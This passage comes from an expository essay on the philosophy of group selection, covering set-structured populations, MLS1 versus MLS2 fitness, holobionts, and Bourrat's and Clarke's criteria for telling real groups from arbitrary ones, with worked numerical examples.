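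Wilson is willing to use K-G space, but he replies that two dimensions are not enough, because it also matters whether offspring disperse widely or compete near where they were born. Birch agrees that the scale of competition matters, and he presents K and G as two important variables without claiming that they give a complete description.

### Individuals that belong to several sets

Human populations often consist of overlapping groups. One person may belong to a workplace, a sports club and a neighbourhood, each with a clear list of members. Such a population resembles neither a set of closed groups nor a lattice. Tarnita, Antal and colleagues (2009) modelled this kind of population mathematically in *Evolutionary dynamics in set structured populations*, mainly to study cultural evolution.

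The model has M sets, and each individual belongs to exactly k of them. Two individuals interact once for every set they share. In each interaction, a cooperator lowers its own payoff by c and raises the other individual's by b, while a defector changes neither. A new generation then replaces the whole population at once. Each new member copies an individual from the old generation, choosing those with higher payoffs more often, and takes on both that individual's strategy and its set memberships. Occasionally a new member picks a random strategy or a random combination of sets instead.

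Sharing a set is not a transitive relation when each individual belongs to two or more sets (k ≥ 2). Someone may share an office with a colleague who shares a sports club with a friend, yet have no set in common with that friend. The sets therefore do not partition the population, even though the membership of each set is clear.

Tarnita and colleagues worked out when cooperators are more common than defectors in the long run. For a large population, with rare changes of strategy and small effects of the game on success, the condition is

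b/c > [k/(M − k)](ν + 2) + [M/(M − k)](ν² + 3ν + 3)/[ν(ν + 2)]

where ν is twice the number of individuals expected to pick new sets in each generation. Take ten sets with one membership each. If ν is 0.1, the benefit must be almost 18 times the cost. At 3.5 it need only be 2.1 times the cost, and at 100 it must again be more than 12 times. When people rarely change sets, nearly everyone ends up in the same ones, so cooperators cannot get away from defectors. When people change sets constantly, cooperators do not stay together long enough to benefit.

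When the rate of switching is at its best and k is much smaller than M, the required ratio is about 1 + 2√(k/M). Belonging to more sets makes cooperation harder because it exposes cooperators to more defectors. In a population of 100 with ten sets, the minimum ratio is 2.17 when each individual belongs to one set, 3.13 when each belongs to two, and 7.94 when each belongs to five.

The mechanism is again correlated interaction. An individual that copies another adopts both its strategy and its set memberships, so individuals with the same strategy tend to share more sets than those with different strategies. If strategy and membership were unrelated, no benefit from cooperation would be large enough for selection to favour it. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) calls the process "spatial selection" because cooperators prevail by clustering in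 physical space or in sets.

In the large-population formula, the threshold depends on k and M only through their ratio. Five sets with one membership each therefore give the same threshold as ten sets with two memberships each, about 3.0 at the best rate of switching. A biologist could calculate a between-group term for the five sets, which form a partition, but not for the ten sets, which overlap. Because the threshold is the same, having a partition affects how a biologist can describe the process but not whether cooperation evolves.

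Overlapping sets can also produce separate groups if individuals are selective about whom they help. In an extended version of the model, cooperators help only those with whom they share at least L sets. With ten sets and five memberships each, raising L from one to five lowers the minimum ratio from 7.94 to 1.16. At L = 5, cooperators help only individuals with identical memberships. Because having the same memberships is an equivalence relation, the population divides into groups that do not overlap, even though the original sets still do. There can be up to 252 such groups, one for each combination of five sets.

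Successful sets gain members in this model because individuals take on the set memberships of those they imitate. But the number of sets never changes, and growing sets do not produce new ones.

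## Groups that interact and groups that reproduce

Some biologists accept models of group selection in which successful groups never produce new ones, because the members of a group still affect one another's success. Others think that selection among groups, like selection among deer, requires the groups themselves to reproduce. The two views can lead to different group boundaries, because individuals that affect one another do not always found new groups together.

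### Interactors, reproducers and two ways of counting

The philosopher David Hull introduced the term "interactor" in 1980 to separate two roles that Richard Dawkins had given to genes. Genes produce copies of themselves and influence how many of those copies survive. Hull assigned the second role to interactors. An interactor, such as a deer that outruns a wolf, is an entity that interacts as a whole with its environment, so that its traits affect what gets reproduced.

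A group can also be an interactor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a gene variant in house mice, the t-allele, that gets into more than 80% of the sperm of males with one copy, instead of the expected half. In some populations, males with two copies are sterile. Mice breed in small groups, and if every male in a group is sterile, the females leave no young and the group dies out. The group is an interactor in this case because its make-up determines whether a fertile female reproduces.

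Hull's definition does not require a group to have offspring, but James Griesemer's concept of a "reproducer" does. A reproducer passes on some of its own material to its offspring, which then develop the ability to reproduce. A honeybee colony does this when it swarms, as a queen and thousands of workers leave the hive to start a new colony. Godfrey-Smith's looser concept does not require shared material. It requires only that one can tell which entity came from which, and roughly where each begins and ends. On either account, a reproducing group gives rise to daughter groups, and these must resemble it for selection among groups to have a lasting effect.

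John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler, who brought contextual analysis into biology, also distinguished two ways of measuring a group's fitness. In multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), fitness is measured by the individuals a group's members produce. A patch of caterpillars that produces many butterflies has high fitness in this sense. In multilevel selection 2 (MLS2), fitness is the number of daughter groups a group produces. All the between-group terms for the ring of eight and the lattice were MLS1 terms, because they were based on counts of individuals.

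One example of MLS2 is the fossil snails that *Models of Group Selection* (Mayo and Gilinsky, 1987) discusses. The groups are species, and a species' fitness is the number of daughter species it leaves. The larvae of some species feed in open water for a long time and drift far, while those of other species do not feed there and usually settle sooner. Over time, the second kind became a larger share of species, possibly because they split into new species more often. Snails that travel less are more likely to form small, isolated populations, which can become separate species.

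### Groups that end before their members mate

The life cycle in Wilson's model separates interaction from reproduction. Mosquito larvae in the same water-filled container compete for food, but the adults mate across a much larger area, and the females lay their eggs in new places. Wilson describes the breeding population as a population of groups as well as of individuals, although each group lasts only as long as the larval stage.

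Differences between the containers still affect evolution because, as *The role of the ecological scaffold* notes, groups of altruists send more individuals into the common pool. But once the adults have mixed, nobody can match a new group to a parent group, since the larvae of five females could have ten parents from ten different containers. Suppose that one container holds 75% altruists and another 25%, and that both release the same number of adults. New groups drawn at random from the mixture will average 50%, whichever container we call their parent. The larvae in a container are therefore an interacting group that leaves no daughter group.

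Griesemer and Shavit (2023) make the same distinction in *Scaffolding individuality*, using beetles that gather on leaves to feed and separate before mating. They consider such trait groups too short-lived to be candidate reproducers, unlike communities that also breed as a unit.

Some cases are intermediate, depending on how migrants travel. In 1978, the biologist Michael Wade pointed out that models of group selection had assumed that migrants from all populations mix before founding new ones. If the founders of each new population instead come from a single old one, a population with 75% altruists will produce new populations that average 75% altruists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, populations then remain much more different from one another, and group selection can be effective under a wider range of conditions. So two species could interact in the same way within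 their groups even though only one of them has groups that reproduce.

Groups can also reproduce without being interactors. Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, model the green alga *Volvox* and its simpler relatives. In the single-celled species, a cell grows large and then divides several times in quick succession. If the new cells stay together for a while and each later grows into a new cluster, the original cluster has reproduced. The daughter clusters resemble their parent because all the cells are clones.

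In one version of the model, sticking together makes no difference to any cell. Some clusters leave more daughters than others, but only because their cells would also have done better alone. Shelton and Michod therefore ask about a cell's counterfactual fitness, the fitness it would have had outside the group. In another version, cells in larger clusters are less likely to die, and selection can favour traits that would harm a solitary cell. Shelton and Michod treat such traits as the sign of group selection. Counting daughter groups alone would not distinguish the two versions.

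### Two colonies with opposite results

The two measures of group fitness can rank the same groups differently. In a hypothetical example from Mayo and Gilinsky, flying beetles each leave more offspring than flightless ones, but a group of flightless beetles founds 100 new groups and a group of flying beetles founds only ten.

A smaller example shows how this affects the covariance. Colonies X and Y have four members each. X has three altruists, and its 12 offspring scatter without starting a colony. Y has one altruist, and its 8 offspring start two colonies.

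| | Colony X | Colony Y | Covariance with proportion of altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of altruists | 0.75 | 0.25 | – |
| Offspring per member (MLS1) | 3 | 2 | +0.125 |
| Daughter colonies (MLS2) | 0 | 2 | −0.25 |

For offspring per member, the average product is (0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 2)/2, or 1.375, and the product of the averages is 0.5 × 2.5, or 1.25, so the covariance is +0.125. For daughter colonies, the average product is 0.25 and the product of the averages is 0.5, so the covariance is −0.25. Selection between colonies therefore favours altruism when measured by offspring per member and opposes it when measured by daughter colonies.

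Both results can correctly describe the same events. Suppose that, within each colony, all members leave the same number of offspring, and that offspring are the same type as their parent. Nine of X's 12 offspring and two of Y's eight are then altruists, so altruists rise from 50% to 55% of all individuals. If each of Y's daughter colonies has one altruist among its four members, the average proportion of altruists in a colony falls from 50% to 25%. Most of the altruists in the new generation do not live in a colony.

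The better measure for predicting the future depends on what happens to the individuals that scattered. If they breed alone or join other colonies, the count of individuals shows how altruism is spreading. If they die because they cannot live outside a colony, X has no lasting descendants, and a biologist who counted 12 offspring did so too early to see this.

Counting daughter colonies requires further decisions about boundaries. Suppose the 12 individuals settle in three loose clusters of four. A biologist who regards the clusters as colonies will count three daughters for X and get an MLS2 covariance of +0.125 instead of −0.25. A colleague who thinks the clusters are too loose to be colonies will still get −0.25, even though the two agree on the parent colonies and on every individual's offspring. MLS2 therefore requires boundaries for the original groups, a rule for recognising groups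 in the next generation, and a rule for deciding which groups are their parents.

### Whether group selection needs groups that reproduce

Wilson's trait groups bewildered Maynard Smith because he thought the original debate was about whether populations have adaptations of their own. He argued that there is no reason to expect groups to evolve traits that ensure their own survival unless they are isolated enough "for like to beget like". Larvae that mix after every generation do not meet that condition. In 1976 he had proposed testing group selection by asking whether animals restrain themselves more often in species with small populations, little migration and frequent extinction.

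Mayo and Gilinsky also require groups to reproduce, but do not think a difference in the number of daughter groups is enough. In their model, the groups must multiply in the same way, the difference in their rates of multiplication must be heritable, and that difference must not be caused by differences in how well individuals do. They require heritability because they want to explain sustained evolutionary change, although they accept that selection can occur without heritability.

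Their last condition excludes cases where a group overflows and founds new groups simply because its members have many offspring, and cases where the events that create new groups benefit individuals more in some groups than in others. Their example is a fly whose maggots lived on hawthorn until, on one account, a mutation attracted some of them to apples. The mutants benefited from living on apples and from mating with one another, so a new species could arise as a by-product of what was good for individual flies. The snails differ because species that travel less would form isolated populations more often, even if their individual snails did no better.

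The overflow explanation cannot apply to colonies X and Y, because Y has more daughter colonies but fewer offspring. Y could still fall under the second exclusion if its members gained more from founding colonies together than X's members would have. The figure of −0.25 would therefore not satisfy Mayo and Gilinsky until someone found out why Y's offspring stayed together.

Godfrey-Smith similarly holds that selection at any level requires entities that reproduce at that level. He therefore treats groups of altruists that disband each generation as marginal cases at best, even if their boundaries are clear.

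Sober and Wilson disagree, because their definition of a group requires only that its members affect one another's fitness. Sober had written in the 1980s that group selection does not require groups to found colonies or die out. Mayo and Gilinsky object that models like his describe a group's influence on its members, and that biologists can include this influence in each individual's fitness. For example, anyone who knew that female mice mate only within their group could have worked out how sterile males affect each female without introducing a second process.

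Elisabeth Lloyd, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, thinks that much of this dispute comes from asking several questions at once. She separates the question of which entities are interactors from those of what gets copied, what benefits in the long run and what has adaptations. Maynard Smith's 1976 test combined the questions about interactors and adaptations. A group of mice with only sterile males can die out as a unit, and so affect the frequency of the t-allele, without having any adaptation. George Williams came close to Lloyd's position in 1985, when he accepted that selection among populations must play a role in evolution but denied that it was important for adaptation. Suárez and Lloyd argue in *Units of Selection* that interactors, reproducers and bearers of adaptations need separate concepts because they are not always the same entities.

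Lloyd's separation seems right for anyone measuring selection. To explain why altruism spreads among mosquito larvae, a biologist needs to know which larvae affect one another, not whether their groups produce daughter groups. Maynard Smith's point about adaptation still matters, but more for some traits than for others. Altruism can improve over many generations even if groups mix, because each altruist passes the trait to its own offspring. But mixing destroys particular combinations of members, such as a favourable ratio of aggressive to docile spiders. A group that leaves no daughters like itself has no direct way to pass on such a ratio.

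### Hosts with their microbes, and biofilms

Biologists still dispute whether some well-known groups reproduce. One such group is the holobiont, an animal or plant together with the microbes that live in and on it. Human gut bacteria supply vitamins and help maintain the immune system, so a person and their microbes respond to many challenges together. Scott Gilbert, Jan Sapp and Alfred Tauber argued in 2012 that the holobiont is a unit of natural selection.

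It is less clear that the community has offspring. A young Hawaiian bobtail squid picks up its luminous bacteria from the surrounding seawater after hatching. These bacteria need not descend from those of its parents, and they can also reproduce outside any squid. Godfrey-Smith therefore denies that the squid and its bacteria together are a unit of selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Griesemer's concept of a reproducer would include them, so people who agree that groups must reproduce can still disagree about this case.

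*Are physiological individuals evolutionary individuals* (2025) defends the holobiont differently, arguing that the host's immune system polices the boundary of the whole and that holobionts differ in ways that affect their fitness. Offspring can inherit some of these differences through immune traits and epigenetic changes, which affect how genes work without altering their sequence. This could explain why parents and offspring have similar microbes even when the offspring do not get them from their parents. This explanation answers the objection that holobionts do not resemble their parents, but not that the microbes have separate lines of descent.

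Biofilms raise the same problem without a host to hold the group together. The bacteria in these mats affect one another's survival, but cells can leave individually and settle among unrelated cells. A new biofilm may then have many parent biofilms or no obvious parent.

Clarke (2016), in *A levels-of-selection approach to evolutionary individuality*, proposes a scale for disputed groups like these. One version divides the absolute value of the between-group term by the sum of the absolute values of the between-group and within-group terms. A group scores 1 if all selection is between groups and 0 if it is all within them. For groups of several species, Clarke suggests a different measure, such as how closely the partners synchronize their reproduction, because biologists do not usually compare the fitness of a squid with that of a bacterium.

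Researchers must identify the right groups before they can use the first version. In the ring of eight, the interacting pairs score 0.25/0.75, or one third, while the shifted pairs score one half even though their members have no effect on each other. Clarke says that the researcher must choose the unit first. She ultimately defines an individual by its capacity to undergo selection at its own level, not by the selection now acting on it. To judge that capacity, she looks for mechanisms that keep selection at the level of the whole.

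### Whether MLS1 and MLS2 are different processes

The philosopher Eugene Earnshaw argued in 2015 that the Price split suits MLS2 group selection but not MLS1. According to Shelton and Michod, he thinks the underlying issue is whether "group selection" refers to the effects of interactions between members or to differences in groups' output. The Price equation detects differences in output. This is a problem in MLS1, where herds can differ in output merely because some contain faster deer.

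Sober and Wilson try to avoid this trouble by applying the Price equation only to sets whose members interact. Shelton and Michod report Samir Okasha's objection that a tiny interaction can then have a large effect on the estimate. For example, Sober and Wilson would find no group selection in random pairs of the six deer, because the deer did not interact. But if each deer changed its partner's output by a thousandth of a fawn, the pairs would count as groups, and on average about 40% of the selection would be group selection.

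In MLS2, colonies take the place of deer. The covariance between a colony's trait and its number of daughter colonies measures selection among colonies, and any difference between parent and daughter colonies belongs in the transmission term. Earnshaw's claim is convincing to this extent, because when the groups themselves reproduce, one wants to measure differences in their output. But the covariance still does not identify a cause. Clusters of algae that have no effect on their cells would still give a nonzero MLS2 covariance if fast-growing cells produced more clusters.

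Bourrat (2023), in *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation*, denies that the two kinds of selection are different processes. He mainly criticizes Okasha's account of how single cells evolved into multicellular organisms. In that account, a group's fitness is at first the average fitness of its cells, then only proportional to that average, and finally independent of it, at which point MLS2 has replaced MLS1. In *Volvox*, for example, some cells maintain the colony and others produce new colonies.

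Bourrat replies that a colony consists only of its members, so it cannot have lasting success unless some of them leave descendants. If fitness means long-term success, and biologists measure it for the same individuals in the same environment, the colony's fitness and its members' fitness must agree. When the two seem to disagree, biologists either have measured them over different periods or under different conditions, or do not know how the members' success relates to the colony's.

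Bourrat's algebra splits the MLS2 result for colonies X and Y into two parts. Relative to the average, X and Y have fitnesses of 1.2 and 0.8 when measured in offspring, and 0 and 2 when measured in daughter colonies. The first part is the covariance between the offspring-based fitnesses and the proportion of altruists, which is +0.05. The second is the covariance between the differences in the two measures (−1.2 for X and +1.2 for Y) and the proportion of altruists, which is −0.30. The two parts sum to the MLS2 figure of −0.25. Bourrat treats the second part as measurement error.

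That description fits if the scattered individuals die. X's members then have no lasting descendants and Y's have two each, so counting individuals also gives −0.25. If the scattered individuals survive on their own, "error" fits less well, because the count of colonies then leaves out more than half of the new generation. Bourrat accepts that the two measures can differ when they concern different individuals.

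Bourrat also allows an exception when groups can change size without limit. Suppose one type of group splits into two each generation while tripling its total membership, and another splits into three while only doubling it. The first type always increases faster if one counts individuals, and the second if one counts groups. But a group of the second type starting with 1,000 members would have descendants averaging less than one member after 18 generations, so this cannot go on for long. He thinks species might be a real exception, because a species can split often while having few members.

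Okasha insists that the difference between MLS1 and MLS2 is factual. He accepts that what happens to a colony depends on what happens to its cells, but denies that this must include selection among cells. Bourrat's argument is stronger if fitness means success over many generations, because a colony's success must eventually show up in the number of its members' descendants. The argument also weakens Mayo and Gilinsky's claim that only group reproduction can involve a separate process, since an individual's long-term fitness would already include the benefits of founding colonies. But a biologist with one season of data has only short-term counts, which can have opposite signs. Bourrat himself recommends keeping the distinction in practice, because counting colonies may be the only option when nobody can trace how cells contribute to a colony's reproduction.

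### Choosing a boundary for each question

To explain why a trait is spreading among individuals, a biologist needs to draw the group boundary where the trait affects fitness, at the stage of life when it has that effect. For competition among mosquito larvae, the boundary is the container they live in, even though the group disbands within weeks. The biologist should then count individuals, including those that leave no group behind.

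To explain why one kind of group is becoming more common, the biologist needs a boundary for tracing parent and daughter groups. For the snails, this is the species boundary, although most snails in a species never meet. The larvae in a container have no such boundary, so their number of daughter groups is undefined, whereas colony X's is zero.

To tell whether groups have adaptations of their own, biologists need to identify both the groups that interact and the groups that reproduce, and the two must roughly coincide for many generations. A honeybee colony comes close to meeting this condition, because its members depend on one another for food and defence, and a swarm carries part of the colony to a new site. But some workers stay behind with a new queen, so a biologist has to decide whether the old hive is the parent of the new colony or one of two daughters.

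## Can real groups be told apart from arbitrary ones?

Biologists can agree that there are two beehives even when they don't know which is the parent. They may not agree on how many groups a biofilm or a stand of jewelweed contains, and philosophers disagree about whether such cases have a correct answer. Conventionalists hold that evolution can be described equally accurately in terms of groups or of individuals. Nominalists hold that biologists may use any grouping as long as they report their results relative to it. Realists hold that some groupings are right and others wrong, regardless of which ones biologists find useful.

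### Two descriptions of the same groups

The main argument for conventionalism is mathematical. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith give formulas for translating between their two descriptions. In a group of n individuals, i of them altruists, let Aᵢ be the expected number of offspring of each altruist and Sᵢ that of each selfish member. The group's total output T and the altruists' share of it, F, are then

Tᵢ = iAᵢ + (n − i)Sᵢ

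Fᵢ = iAᵢ / Tᵢ

T and F also determine A and S, since Aᵢ = FᵢTᵢ/i and Sᵢ = (1 − Fᵢ)Tᵢ/(n − i), so the two pairs contain the same information. The group counts as part of each individual's surroundings when we use A and S, and as something with its own fitness when we use T and F.

Sober and Wilson accept that the individual description gives correct predictions but insist that only the multilevel one captures the causes. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith leave causes aside and recommend switching between the descriptions, which they call "gestalt-switching pluralism", because each makes different facts easy to see. In the ring of eight, for example, an individual paired with an altruist leaves four offspring if it helps and five if it doesn't. Paired with a selfish individual, it leaves one if it helps and two if it doesn't. Not helping yields one more offspring in both cases, so selfishness spreads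 when pairs form at random. This is hard to see from the pairs' total outputs of eight, six and four, but those totals make it obvious that each altruist adds two offspring to a pair.

Both descriptions sort individuals by the number of altruists in their group, so a biologist must identify the groups before using either. The formulas for translating between the descriptions work equally well for the wrong groups. In the ring's shifted pairs, altruists average 2.5 offspring and selfish individuals 3.5, whatever the make-up of the pair. The formulas correctly convert these averages into an output of six for a mixed pair, with 5/12 of it going to the altruist, and back. But if all the altruists now pair up with each other, the averages from the shifted pairs predict 2.5 offspring for each altruist, while those from the interacting pairs correctly predict four.

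So the choice between individual and group descriptions may be conventional once the groups are fixed, but it doesn't follow that the choice of groups is conventional too. Bourrat adds that an animal is a group of cells. If the difference between levels were purely conventional, the evolution of multicellular bodies from single cells would be too, but most biologists think it really happened. He concedes that some metaphysicians would still accept that it is conventional.

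### Results relative to a grouping

Glymour's argument that data cannot reveal which groups are real leads towards nominalism. According to *Cross-Unit Causation and the Identity of Groups*, the alternatives to untestable definitions "either require or invite a nominalism about groups", which many theorists reject. A nominalist would report that the ring's between-group term is +0.25 relative to the interacting pairs and −0.125 relative to the shifted ones. These results do not conflict, just as someone can be the tallest in a family and the shortest in a basketball team.

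Nominalism is consistent, and it discourages biologists from reporting a between-group term without stating the grouping they used. It also allows them to prefer one grouping for a particular purpose. Someone who wants to predict what happens when altruists change partners, for example, should use the interacting pairs. Those pairs suit the purpose because individuals 1 and 2 affect each other, whatever grouping a biologist chooses. A realist can say that this fact makes the grouping right, while a nominalist can say that it makes the grouping useful. Nominalism seems more natural for a row of plants that shade their neighbours, because any division into separate groups splits plants that affect each other.

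Bourrat applies an argument about populations to the groups within them. The philosopher Roberta Millstein argued in 2009 that if redrawing a population's boundary could change whether natural selection was occurring in it, selection could not explain what Darwin wanted it to explain. A nominalist could reply that the total change in the ring, a fall in altruism from 50% to 41.7%, is the same under every grouping, so selection in the population as a whole still explains it. This reply seems adequate for the ring but less so for the evolution of bodies, where biologists want to explain how the groups themselves came to exist.

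### Bourrat's two conditions

Bourrat defended realism in his 2021 book by arguing that genuine levels of selection involve functional units. In 2022 he proposed two conditions for recognising such units, to solve the arbitrary unit problem.

Bourrat first distinguishes potential from actual units of selection. If everyone in the ring were selfish, each of the eight would leave two offspring and there would be no selection to measure. But they would have the same partners, and selection could begin as soon as a mutation produced an altruist. He therefore wants a test of whether a group could take part in selection, and he states its conditions without reference to fitness.

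The condition he calls functional nonadditivity requires that a group's trait differ from what its members would contribute on their own. A herd of fast deer fails because its average speed is the same whether someone times the deer together or one at a time. A biofilm passes if its bacteria resist an antibiotic better together than their separate resistances would predict. Passing shows that the members interact, but not that the biologist has put the boundary in the right place.

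To tell real groups from arbitrary ones, Bourrat adds compositional stability, which requires groups with the same make-up to have the same character. If a biologist's boundaries cut across real groups, they will usually cut each one differently. Two groups with the same make-up will then contain different interactions and behave differently.

Bourrat illustrates the conditions with black and white particles that live in groups of four. A group is spiky if it has exactly two particles of each colour, and otherwise smooth. In a small version of his example, sixteen particles form a ring in this order, with spaces between the real groups:

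BWBW BWBW BWWW BBBW

The first two groups are spiky and the last two are smooth. Each particle in a spiky group scores a quarter and each particle in a smooth group scores 0, so a whole spiky group scores 1 and a whole smooth group scores 0. A biologist who cannot see the real boundaries might divide the ring in any of the following ways.

| Grid | Groups with the same make-up | Their scores |
|---|---|---|
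| The real fours | Two, each with two of both colours | 1 and 1 |
| Fours moved along by two places | Four, each with two of both colours | 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5 |
| Pairs | Six, each with one of both colours | 0.5 in four pairs, 0 in two |
| Eights | Two, each with four of both colours | 2 and 0 |

Every grid passes the test for functional nonadditivity, because adding up a fixed contribution from each colour could not produce these scores. Only the real fours pass the test for compositional stability. The shifted fours fail it most clearly, since all four groups have the same make-up but three different scores among them.

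A biologist could test grids of every size and starting point this way. If none passed, Bourrat would take this as evidence that the population has no groups, only individuals that interact with their neighbours.

### The version with a formula

In 2023 Bourrat stated compositional stability in another way, which suits experiments better. A real group should keep the same character when the individuals around it change, provided its own make-up and the rest of its environment stay the same. He also built functional nonadditivity into the Price equation. He writes each individual's trait as

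z = α + γ

where α is the value the trait would have if the individual were alone and γ is the difference that company makes. With faithful copying, the change in the average trait is then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, α) + Cov(w, γ) = b_α Var(α) + b_γ Var(γ)

where b_α and b_γ are the slopes of relative fitness against α and γ. Bourrat counts the α part as individual selection and the γ part as group selection. But the groups must be real. He requires that individuals with the same α have the same γ whenever their groups have the same character.

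Suppose twelve bacteria live in pairs. Six are weak, with a resistance of 1 when alone, and six are strong, with a resistance of 3. Two pairs contain only weak cells, two contain only strong cells and two are mixed. Pairing adds 2 to the resistance of each cell in a mixed pair but has no effect in the other pairs. If each cell leaves as many offspring as its resistance, average resistance rises by 0.708, of which 0.375 is individual selection and 0.333 is group selection. The between-group term in the Price equation would be 0.583, which is larger than 0.333 because pairs of strong cells leave more offspring than pairs of weak ones, even though pairing doesn't change the resistance of either.

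Unlike the other two methods, Bourrat's formula does not depend on how the cells are partitioned, because neither of its parts contains a group average. If a biologist paired the twelve cells differently on paper, the Price terms could change, but the values of 0.375 and 0.333 would not, because each cell's γ depends on the cells that were actually around it. Boundaries matter only for deciding whether to call the γ part group selection.

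However, the formula only detects group effects on the trait. In the ring, an altruist remains an altruist whether or not it has a partner, so γ is zero for everyone. The formula would attribute the entire fall in altruism to individual selection, even though having an altruistic partner adds three offspring. A biologist could take the number of offspring as the trait instead, but would then explain a change in offspring number rather than in altruism.

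Faithful copying is also a demanding assumption here. A cell that gained 2 units of resistance from its partner would have to pass on the extra resistance, but its daughters would normally have it only if they also lived in mixed pairs. Bourrat leaves group reproduction out of his analysis. He also assumes that α and γ are independent, so that strong cells on average gain no more from their partners than weak ones do, though he expects biologists could relax this assumption.

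Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, takes the groups as genuine and asks whether selection can favour a trait in groups while opposing it in individuals. He argues that selection at the two levels cannot be independent in reality, even when the groups are real, for the same reason that he denies that MLS1 and MLS2 are different processes. He thinks the levels can be independent in a weaker sense that is compatible with this dependence, but that neither the Price equation nor contextual analysis captures this weaker sense.

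### Testing the ring of eight

Bourrat's conditions apply to any character of a group, so one can test the ring using average output. Assume that a lone altruist still gives up one offspring and so leaves one, while a lone selfish individual leaves two. The eight individuals would then leave 12 offspring on their own, but together they left 24. However the ring is divided, at least one group's output must differ from what its members would have produced alone, so functional nonadditivity cannot rule out any partition.

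Compositional stability does no better at first. The two mixed interacting pairs both average three offspring, as they should, but so do the two mixed shifted pairs, 4 with 5 and 8 with 1. The shifted pairs pass only because each happens to receive help from exactly one outsider. Of the 105 ways to pair the eight individuals, 32 pass.

Bourrat recognises that a false grouping can meet his criterion if a group's character changes linearly with its make-up, as it does in the shifted pairs, which average 3.5, 3 and 2.5 offspring with no, one and two altruists. He recommends testing several characters under different conditions, so that a false grouping is very unlikely to pass by chance. He accepts that if one still passed, his criterion would fail.

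Each member's own number of offspring is another character to compare. In both mixed interacting pairs, the altruist leaves one offspring and the selfish individual leaves five. In the shifted mixed pairs, the altruist and the selfish individual leave one and five in one pair but four and two in the other, which shows that the shifted boundary is false. But this test can't rule out 12 of the 105 possible pairings, including one that puts individual 3 with 6 and 4 with 5, although neither pair interacts.

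The 2023 version offers a better test. If a researcher turned individual 6 into an altruist, its partner, 5, would gain three offspring. The average output of the shifted pair 4 and 5 would rise from 3 to 4.5, although neither member had changed. Changing an individual outside an interacting pair in this way would not affect the pair's output. Experiments like this are also needed on Godfrey-Smith's lattice, because its two rows of altruists and two rows of selfish individuals are so regular that any two blocks with the same make-up have the same output.

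The groups of four in the ring are harder to judge. No help crosses their boundaries, so they pass the test of changing the outsiders. One has three altruists and the other has one, so the ring has no two fours with the same make-up to compare. In a larger population, some fours would contain two altruists. If the altruists were partners, the four members would leave 4, 4, 2 and 2 offspring. If each altruist had a selfish partner, they would leave 1, 5, 1 and 5. The average is three in both cases, but the two altruists together leave eight offspring in the first case and two in the second. Compositional stability therefore favours the pairs over the fours, whereas observing who helps whom could not decide between them.

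But the same reasoning could reject some genuine groups. Two animals may have the same numbers of each type of cell and still differ because the cells are in different places. Bourrat could count the members' arrangement as part of a group's make-up, but then the fours would pass too. His two ways of stating compositional stability are not equivalent, because a group can be closed to outside influence and still behave differently depending on which members are next to each other.

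### Practical limits and Lloyd's reply

Bourrat anticipates the objection that no two natural groups will ever match exactly. He replies that his conditions are ideals, and that biologists can use statistical tests to decide whether groups are similar enough. But the biologists first need groups with similar make-ups. Groups of ten with two types of member have only 11 possible make-ups. With five types there are 1,001, so a biologist with 50 groups might find hardly any that match.

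Isolating the members can be even harder, because a cell or a bee may not survive alone. Bourrat suggests using the nearest available substitute, such as a solitary ancestor or a closely related species. In experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, researchers compared lineages evolved under group-level selection with their ancestors, which were assumed to live more independently. Others have compared single-celled relatives of *Volvox* with the cells of its many-celled relatives. These comparisons are informative, but an ancestor or relative may also differ in ways unrelated to living in a group.

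In her notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Elisabeth Lloyd rejects Bourrat's complaint about contextual analysis. She replies that Heisler and Damuth meant the method for use in empirical studies, not for settling in theory what the units of selection are. Heisler and Damuth themselves warned that it cannot demonstrate causes on its own. In 1988 they wrote that finding out whether a "valid possible unit of selection" is functioning as one at a given moment requires empirical investigation.

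This is a good defence of contextual analysis, since a method isn't defective just because it doesn't do a different job. But the 1988 statement presupposes a valid possible unit, while Bourrat asks what makes a unit valid. Even if his two conditions need more work, they give biologists something to look for, which a call for empirical investigation does not.

Lloyd also suspects that when critics such as Bourrat and Okasha ask for a cohesive interactor, they usually expect the group to have adaptations of its own. These two conditions don't require that. Two unrelated bacteria that briefly protect each other from an antibiotic could meet both without any history of selection on pairs.

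### Clarke's policing and demarcation mechanisms

Ellen Clarke's criterion depends on what keeps a group together as a unit of selection. In *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* (2013), she counts at least fifteen definitions of an individual organism in the literature and shows that the choice between them can affect measurements.

Her main example is the aphid. Female aphids clone themselves all summer and reproduce sexually once, at the end of the season. If an individual is everything that grows from one fertilised egg, a summer's clone of thousands of insects is a single individual, but if the starting cell need not be fertilised, each insect is an individual. Suppose every insect in a clone carries the same version of a gene in spring, but by autumn 80% carry a fitter mutant version. A biologist who counts only whole clones as individuals will miss this selection and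 wrongly expect next year's clones to carry mostly the old version.

Clarke proposes that an individual must have two kinds of mechanism, which she defines by their effects on selection:

- A policing mechanism limits selection among the parts of an object. When an animal develops from a single cell, for example, its cells are nearly identical genetically, so selection has little variation to act on.
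- A demarcation mechanism maintains or increases the capacity for selection between whole objects. Sexual reproduction does this by making offspring differ from one another, and a cell wall does it by keeping the contents of different cells from mixing.

To be counted, an object needs both policing and the capacity to take part in selection. A human muscle cell has plenty of policing, but the body has suppressed its capacity to take part in selection, so population biologists do not count it. Some mechanisms can serve both functions. A vertebrate's immune system destroys mutant cells inside the body. In the sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri*, which forms colonies on rocks, an immune reaction can create a barrier of scar tissue that prevents neighbouring colonies from fusing.

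For the aphids, a biologist should therefore ask whether heritable differences in fitness can arise within clones, between clones or both. The insects carry bacteria that affect their reproduction and pass these bacteria on to their young, so even genetically identical aphids can differ in heritable ways. Clarke advises measuring selection at every level where the capacity for it is more than negligible.

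She treats individuality as a matter of degree, which also helps to explain how it begins. If only fully formed individuals could undergo selection at their own level, selection could not have produced the complex mechanisms that make them individuals. She imagines a population of freely mixing cells in which a mutation makes some cells slightly sticky. The sticky cells form clumps that can differ slightly in fitness, although selection among clumps did not produce the stickiness. Selection among the clumps can then favour mechanisms that hold each clump together better.

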